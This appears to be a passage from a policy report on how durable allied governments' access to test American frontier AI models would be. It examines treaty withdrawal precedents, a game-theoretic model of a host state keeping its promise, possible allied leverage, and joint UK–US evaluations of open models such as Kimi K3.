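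The US Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty, and in practice presidents do it alone. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without ruling on Carter's power. Four of the nine justices thought it was a political question for the other branches to settle. In 2002 a federal judge also dismissed a challenge to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

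Congress has tried to limit this freedom for one alliance, NATO. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave it without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An ally could ask for the same protection for an AI treaty but could not rely on it, because no court has tested whether the restriction is constitutional.

Congress can also override a treaty without withdrawing from it, by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. American courts give statutes and directly enforceable treaties equal legal rank, and apply the later one if they conflict (*Whitney v. Robertson*, 1888). The United States would still be in breach of the treaty under international law.

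Judges do try to avoid reading a statute as overriding a treaty. A 1987 statute banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping an office in the United States, and the Justice Department tried to use it to close the organisation's mission to the United Nations in New York. The treaty under which the United States hosts the UN protected the mission. In 1988 a federal court ruled that Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the treaty, and the mission stayed open. Foreign testers whose access rested on a treaty could make the same argument against a vaguely worded secrecy law, but they would lose if Congress named them in it.

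Many treaties also have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey a ruling about Mexican prisoners, but held that neither the treaties behind the ruling nor an instruction from the president could bind Texas. A treaty on AI testing would reliably override export law only if Congress passed a statute to implement it.

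An ally that sued in an American court might not get a hearing. In 1999 Germany asked the Supreme Court to stop the execution of a German citizen in Arizona, relying on an order from the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court refused, doubting that a foreign government could bring such a claim and that the United States had consented to be sued. The International Court can hear a complaint against the United States only if the United States has agreed to its jurisdiction. After losing a case Mexico had brought over Mexican prisoners, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue.

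### Open Skies and the North Korean inspectors

No treaty yet gives foreigners a right to inspect an AI model, but two older treaties gave them rights to inspect military or nuclear sites. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, more than thirty countries could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. The visiting country had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, and the host could restrict a flight for safety reasons but not for national security. Any member could buy copies of the pictures. Russian crews photographed American military bases under these terms. An AI treaty with equivalent terms would oblige the United States to let British testers examine even its most sensitive models.

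The right sometimes lapsed in practice while the treaty was in force. A dispute between Russia and Georgia kept the members from agreeing on flight quotas for 2018, and regular flights stopped for the year. The United States also complained that Russia had restricted flights over its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia.

On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave formal notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The treaty required six months' notice, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Congress had passed a law the previous December requiring the administration to inform it at least 120 days before giving notice. Together the two periods would have given the allies about ten months' warning. The administration skipped the 120 days, and no court stopped the withdrawal. In September the Justice Department advised that the law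 unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power over treaties.

Several European governments publicly regretted the US decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left over a dispute with Russia, but because one treaty covered everyone, its allies also lost their right to fly observation flights over American territory. Britain might therefore be safer with its own agreement on AI testing than as one of many members of a treaty that included China. The US withdrawal was also hard to reverse. The US Air Force retired its observation aircraft, and the Biden administration decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

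Still, the United States respected the six-month notice period, and that much notice would be valuable in AI. A notice served on 1 April 2026 would have run until 1 October. In that time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so UK AISI would have had a right to test all three.

North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors with only a few days' notice. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons. In late 2002, after the United States accused it of a secret uranium programme and suspended fuel aid, North Korea announced that it would restart a mothballed reactor at Yongbyon. On 21 December it began breaking the agency's seals and disabling its cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December,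 and they left on 31 December.

North Korea was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. It announced its withdrawal only on 10 January 2003, to take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. In February 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which imposed no sanctions on the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

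An American president would face far worse consequences for expelling allied inspectors than North Korea did for expelling its inspectors, and no president has treated a treaty with Britain this way. But a foreign tester in an American facility would also depend on the host for entry and for a connection to the model, and the host could cut off both before any notice expired. North Korea's expulsion was at least public knowledge within days, but the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic became public only because Politico reported it. If a treaty fixed the inspection dates, a missed test would alert the ally even if no official explained it.

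The United States' agreement with the IAEA is a likelier template for an AI treaty than the Open Skies Treaty, whose terms are probably more open than Washington would offer. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States has no duty to accept inspections, but it volunteers civilian sites for them. It excludes activities of direct national security significance and decides for itself which those are. A similar AI treaty would secure access to commercial models but give allies no right to see a model once Washington had declared it a security matter. Washington could therefore end access to that model without revoking any commitment.

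The table compares the promises a foreign overseer might obtain from an American developer or from the United States.

| Form | Who can end it | Notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's pledge | The developer, or the US government by order or request | None | No lawsuit; public criticism only |
| Binding contract with a developer | The developer by breach, or the US government by order | None for an order | Damages for a breach, but probably not if an order made the tests illegal |
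| Government memorandum | Either government | 180 days in the US–UK deal, which the United States suspended without using the clause | Diplomatic protest |
| Exemption in export rules | The Commerce Department | None | A developer could sue on narrow grounds |
| US statute | Congress; the president, if the law allows waivers | Usually months of public debate; a waiver could be immediate | A developer could sue; a foreign institute could if the law expressly allowed it |
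| Treaty | The president by withdrawal; Congress can override it by statute | Six months for Open Skies; three for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea expelled inspectors within days | An international court if the United States has accepted its jurisdiction; American courts are doubtful |

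## What would make a host state keep its promise

The legal form of a promise determines how quickly the United States could end an ally's access, but whether it would want to end that access depends on what it would lose by doing so. Game theorists model such problems as repeated games, in which the same two sides deal with each other repeatedly and each can punish the other for breaking its word.

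### The commitment game

Suppose the host has promised an ally's testers access to its frontier models. In return, the ally cooperates in ways worth 2 units a year to the host, for example by finding flaws in the models and sharing intelligence. In any year, the host can exclude the testers for a one-off gain, perhaps by launching a model sooner or avoiding the risk of a leak. The ally stops cooperating from the following year and may also impose a penalty, such as a trade restriction.

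A discount factor measures how much the host values the future. At a factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now, and a benefit the year after for 0.81. The factor falls if the host becomes impatient or doubts that the ally will still be useful. At 0.9, future cooperation is worth 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 and so on, which adds up to 18. The host keeps its promise if

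yearly value × factor ÷ (1 − factor) + penalty ≥ one-off gain

A host therefore keeps its promise if it would gain 10 by breaking it but lose 18. But suppose the factor falls to 0.5 because the host expects a decisive lead in AI to make its partners dispensable. The same cooperation is then worth 2, and the host breaks its promise unless the penalty is at least 8. If the gain also rises to 20 because the new model is a more valuable secret, the penalty must be at least 18.

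| Discount factor | Value of future cooperation | One-off gain | Smallest penalty that keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 18 |

A host can be tempted to break its promise even if it is not sure of gaining a decisive lead. With a gain of 10 and no penalty, it breaks the promise once its discount factor drops below about 0.83. A host that starts at 0.9 reaches that threshold if it sees a 7 or 8% chance each year that it will stop needing the ally (0.9 × 0.926 ≈ 0.83).

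The figure of 18 also holds only if the ally stops cooperating for good, which few allies would do. If it stopped for one year, the host would lose only 1.8, and if it stopped for three, about 4.9. Neither loss would deter a host that stood to gain 10. Britain is not publicly known to have suspended any cooperation over the White House request of September 2026.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. That is harder than making a credible promise to an ally, but two difficulties they identify affect both. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, the officials who have to keep the promise may not be the ones who made it, or may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

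Their analysis also implies that an expensive gesture may reassure nobody. If Washington paid for a secure testing centre for allied evaluators, the allies would learn little about its intentions, because a government that planned to exclude them later would have the same reason to pay. Only a penalty for breaking the promise would change the host's incentives. A public promise creates one, since a government that breaks it looks dishonest, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders who broke their word to an adversary. Voters might care more about promises to an ally, though probably not much about a promise to let it test models.

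An ally's problem is easier in one respect, because a smaller penalty might deter the host. The state that Patell and Guest consider might gain lasting dominance by breaking its word, while a state that shuts out twenty foreign testers gains much less. They also stress that a decisive lead may be technically impossible. That uncertainty helps the ally because, if both governments knew the year in which the ally would become dispensable, the host would have no reason to keep its promise the year before. Knowing this, the ally would stop cooperating that year, so the host would have nothing to lose by breaking the promise a year earlier, and so on back to the present.

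### What could supply the penalty

A penalty deters the host only if the host believes the ally would impose it, so the harm it would do to the ally matters as much as the harm it would do to the host.

The penalty allies can threaten most easily is restricting **market access**. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the American industry needs foreign customers because developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, and because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world (quoted in Willison 2026). A host that cuts off foreign customers therefore loses sales even if allies do nothing. If it excludes only foreign testers, it loses sales only if the ally responds by banning the model.

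An ally can impose such a ban quickly, but like a recall under the EU's AI Act, it would hurt the ally's own users. In a crisis, the host might already be keeping its new model for itself, and the ally could then ban only older models that its hospitals and banks relied on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says that a country without a frontier developer can use its market and laws to influence what developers must demonstrate. But it reports the view of Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, that using domestic regulation to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive.

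Forethought, a research group, recommends that allies adopt as much American AI as they can, so that developers would lose more by cutting them off. That would give developers a reason to lobby Washington for their customers, but it would also make an ally's threat to ban American AI less believable, because a ban would hurt the ally more.

Withholding **chipmaking equipment** could do more damage to the host. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the American chip industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and for wafers and high-bandwidth memory. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes how a coalition could use these supplies as a "coercion shield", withholding them from American chip companies if Washington blocked chip sales to the coalition. He expects the threat to work partly because Nvidia, which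 designs most of the chips, would lobby the US government to back down.

An embargo of this kind works slowly because chips already installed in data centres keep running. At an annual discount factor of 0.5, a penalty that arrives two years late counts for a quarter of its size, so it would have to be 32 to deter as well as an immediate penalty of 8. The suppliers could act faster by refusing to service machines already in use.

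The ally would also have to expect retaliation, which Brookings says could include new licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, and the use of security relationships to discourage participation. American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington might claim legal control over the machines the ally was threatening to withhold. Brookings concludes that allies should not use these supplies as pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

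Using this leverage could also destroy it, because it would give the United States a strong reason to develop its own suppliers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends preserving the current concentration of the supply chain and warns that many such losses are difficult or impossible to reverse. Allies therefore gain more from threatening to withhold equipment than from actually withholding it.

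**Data-centre sites** on an ally's soil would let it act within hours, because it could cut their power without anyone's help. This would resemble the escrow that Patell and Guest discuss, in which a state puts up assets and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. But the host state decides what to put there. It could train its best models at home and use the foreign sites mainly to serve foreign customers, who would then suffer first from a shutdown. Shutting down the sites would also scare other investors away from the ally.

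Forethought suggests that allies might eventually demand kill switches on data centres inside the United States, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. It envisages this only much later, once governments have understood what superintelligence would mean, and it is hard to imagine any American government agreeing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a less violent option, in which devices attached to AI chips enforce agreed rules and could give several states a mutual veto over development or deployment. States would rarely use the veto, but those behind in AI development could use it as leverage in negotiations. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might still need several years of development.

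**Intelligence cooperation** might become more valuable to the host in a crisis, since Washington would want everything its allies knew if it feared a Chinese breakthrough. But allies usually depend more on American intelligence than the United States depends on theirs. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht named intelligence sharing and American support over Ukraine among the things the United States could withdraw if Europeans tried to build a rival model. A British government that stopped sharing signals intelligence would risk losing American warnings of terrorist attacks in order to test a model, so Washington would probably not believe a threat to do so. An ally could more plausibly threaten to withhold the results of its own tests of Chinese models, but losing them might matter little to the host.

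**Joint action by several states** could increase any of these penalties. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, summarises a proposal that Judith Dada published in the Economist after the June 2026 shutdown. The coalition would combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Each is fragile alone, but together they might be enough to bargain for access.

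The host's obvious response is to buy off one member. Suppose four states can each impose a penalty of 2.5, for a total of 10. That exceeds the 8 needed in the example, but if one drops out, the total falls to 7.5 and the host breaks its promise. Leicht expects Washington to offer some close ally large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he thinks Britain is the most likely recipient. He suggests that coalition members irrevocably commit most of their money and facilities in advance.

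American officials have also considered asking allies for exclusivity. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters on 14 August, which said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a coalition of American allies.

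### Import deals, the Vassal's Wager and the Oxford blueprint

Before the June order, Leicht had argued that allies should buy access to frontier AI through long-term agreements with several developers. In these "compute for access" deals, a government would help provide data centres and power, and developers would guarantee capacity for its public services and companies. He identified three risks for the buyer: rising prices, rationing when computing power is scarce, and a complete cut-off. He recommended that buyers spread computing capacity over several countries, keep a few secure data centres under national control, and sign contracts that let them switch supplier. He thought a complete cut-off would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and ruin its companies' business for a long time.

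Washington then cut off Anthropic's foreign customers and restored their access after 18 days. The quick reversal fits Leicht's view that a long cut-off would be very damaging to the United States, but the prospect of that damage did not deter officials from starting one. He argues in *The Moonshot* that the effect on allies was not the goal and that officials had not seriously considered it. If he is right, the game above assumes the host calculated more than it did. A penalty cannot deter officials who never think about it, and the State Department, which might have reminded them, had no formal say in the order.

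Making deals with several developers also helps an overseer less than it helps a customer, because testing one developer's model reveals little about another's. The framework agreements could help more, because a government that provides sites and electricity could ask for testing rights in the same contract. It could then withhold the sites and electricity if the developer stopped sending models, even if the US government had asked the developer to stop.

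A more pessimistic argument holds that no deal would survive the host state gaining a decisive lead. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. If each had an independent chance of, for illustration, 70%, all three would happen about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Even then, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" against the superpower. In terms of the game, the discount factor and the penalty would both fall close to zero.

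*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same possibility as a move from anarchy, in which no state has authority over the others, to hierarchy. An overseer could then inspect only what the dominant state chose to show.

The Vassal's Wager argument assumes that once AI automates AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Its proponents concede that if progress levels off before then, the future becomes much harder to predict, because access to AI would no longer overwhelmingly determine which states prevail. Patell and Guest add that a state with a decisive advantage would have to keep the harm from any retaliation below a disastrous level, which is very hard when its rivals have nuclear weapons. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as evidence that dependence can be tolerable. The country relies on American technology, but Washington values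 it as a partner because its investments strengthen the United States' global position. This example is persuasive only while Washington still wants foreign capital, and that might change.

Forethought broadly accepts the danger and concludes that allies should bargain early, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead. It wants them to press now for transparency about model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, for powerful models used by the US government. That would be a form of oversight, and allies could keep checking it for years if the documents had to be public. Forethought also proposes designing superintelligence to refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. But it admits that this design would be truly binding only if the United States permanently handed military and political power to AI, and that other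 states would find the arrangement very hard to verify.

The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies avoid depending on American or Chinese systems by pooling their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models together. It argues that if countries without frontier models adopt American or Chinese ones, the supplier can restrict service or keep its best models for itself, and if they don't, they fall behind economically and militarily. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

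Computing power is the main obstacle. According to the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, or about 7% as many. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster of chips behind it $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. Leicht's rough estimate for a comparable project is $500 billion over four years. Much of the difference arises because he also counts the experiments behind a successful training run, about $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to maintain support among voters and host regions. The blueprint suggests that clever technical choices could replace some of this spending, while Leicht thinks heavy spending is the only proven way to reach the frontier. His view is supported by the failure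 of second-tier developers to catch up so far.

He doubts that governments will pay, and told Reed that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. The United States could also obstruct the project by withholding chips and the AI coding agents its engineers would need.

A joint frontier model might help to keep American promises because the United States would have more to gain from its partners, much as Britain's hydrogen bomb helped to restore atomic cooperation. If the United States expected to keep needing them and its discount factor stayed at 0.8 instead of falling to 0.5, future cooperation would be worth 8, and a penalty of 2 would be enough to offset a gain of 10 from breaking its promise. But the partners would still need to test American models, and they would now be competitors too. American developers would have a new reason to keep the partners' testers out,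 since anything the testers learned about how a model was built could help the rival project.

### What a host cannot take back

An ally that loses access keeps some of what it gained, but not all of that stays useful for long. Results about safeguards go out of date fastest. Those on Fable 5 did so within weeks of its launch, when Anthropic gave it a new classifier. Results about capability stay accurate for as long as people use the model, but they soon stop covering the most advanced models. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so an institute that lost access after testing either of the first two would have been a model behind within about three months.

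Trained evaluators keep their skills for longer, probably a few years. Someone who can build a realistic simulated network, or tell whether a model was unable to do a task or refused to, can apply that skill to any model. But evaluators need practice on strong models to learn to get the best performance out of them, and a developer can hire evaluators away at any time.

An ally that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep testing the model indefinitely without the host state's help. UK AISI is not publicly known to hold the weights of any closed American model, so in practice this advantage comes from open models. Stored weights also become outdated as newer models are released, though an ally can still use them to check whether a newly discovered jailbreak works on older models that people continue to run.

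The ability to test newly released open models is the most durable of these assets, because each release renews it. For example, Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model.

One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

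In the other test, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and was built with a route for the attack, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected companies but is weaker evidence of a danger to well-guarded ones.

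The assessment is only a partial example of testing without anyone's permission. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so whoever hosted the model could have ended the institutes' access. The institutes also ran only a limited selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. AISI had said it would test the model on the same basis as other open models after the release.

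The comparison with American models also relied on the kind of access that Washington could revoke, since the institutes tested those models with their safeguards disabled. Without that access, UK AISI could still have found that Kimi K3 reached step 17, but not that the leading American models reached step 28.5. It could have warned British companies that a Chinese open model could attack a weak network, but it could not have told ministers how far the open models trailed the closed ones.

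An institute that lost access could use open models as a delayed view of the closed frontier. If the best open model performs like a closed model from six months earlier, the institute knows roughly what closed models could do at that time. The delay seems to be getting shorter. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports UK AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk that year. A shorter delay would make open models a better substitute for access, but also more dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press developers not to release open models that come close to dangerous capability levels. If the agencies succeeded, the institute would lose its view of the frontier at about the time models became dangerous, when it would need that view most.

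### Whether a breach works as a warning

A promise the host can revoke might still be useful, because breaking it would alert the ally that something had changed. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes an immediate backlash across Europe to the June order, with politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders calling for AI sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found allied governments' reactions more mixed.

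Losing access is a useful warning only if it is evidence of the danger the ally cares about, and governments can end access for many other reasons, such as a trade dispute or a quarrel with a developer. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is hiding a dangerous new model, and that a host with such a model would end access 80% of the time and a host without one 20% of the time. If the host breaks its promise and ends access, the ally should raise its estimate to about 31% (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18)). If hosts without such a model ended access only 2% of the time, the estimate would rise to about 82% (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.018)).

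The June order looks like the less informative kind of breach, since the government was concerned about a model that its developer had already announced and put on sale. A promise that made casual withdrawals harder would therefore also help the ally learn much more from a breach, even if it could not stop a determined host.

The ally also has to act on the warning. European leaders called for independence in June, but the EU joined Pax Silica late the same month, after France had at first opposed it. Europe could still build its own alternatives, which takes years, but joining did little to penalize Washington. According to Chicago Policy Review, allies may develop their own capacity or move closer to China if American restrictions are too broad or unpredictable. A host that took that risk seriously would have a reason to avoid another open breach, but it might do so by withdrawing access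 more quietly next time.

The threat of losing cooperation deters a host less if it can withdraw access without the ally noticing. In the game, a host with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its promise because it would gain 10 by breaking it but lose cooperation worth 18. If there is only an even chance that the ally will ever find out, the expected loss falls to 9, and the host breaks its promise.

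Allies may never respond to a slow withdrawal of access, even if they can see it happening. Suppose an institute has 14 days with each new model, and the developer takes away one day at every release. No ally would risk a wider dispute over a single day, yet after 14 releases the institute would have no time left. A written minimum would help, because any cut below it would be a clear breach.

Access can also narrow without anyone breaking a promise. According to ORF Middle East, within weeks of announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic proposed to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120, and the White House blocked the plan. On 5 May, more than a month before the June order, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that people should not assume it would always get early access to frontier models. Neither Singapore nor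 the foreign institutions that might have been on the longer list had a broken commitment to complain about.

The warning fails completely if the host keeps its promise for every commercial model and develops a more dangerous one in secret. Patell and Guest think other states might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States to rule out a hidden model. *The Closing Window* proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal models can do, partly so that each can judge whether the other is approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. An ally could ask for the same information, and might then notice a large data centre whose work did not match any model its testers had seen.
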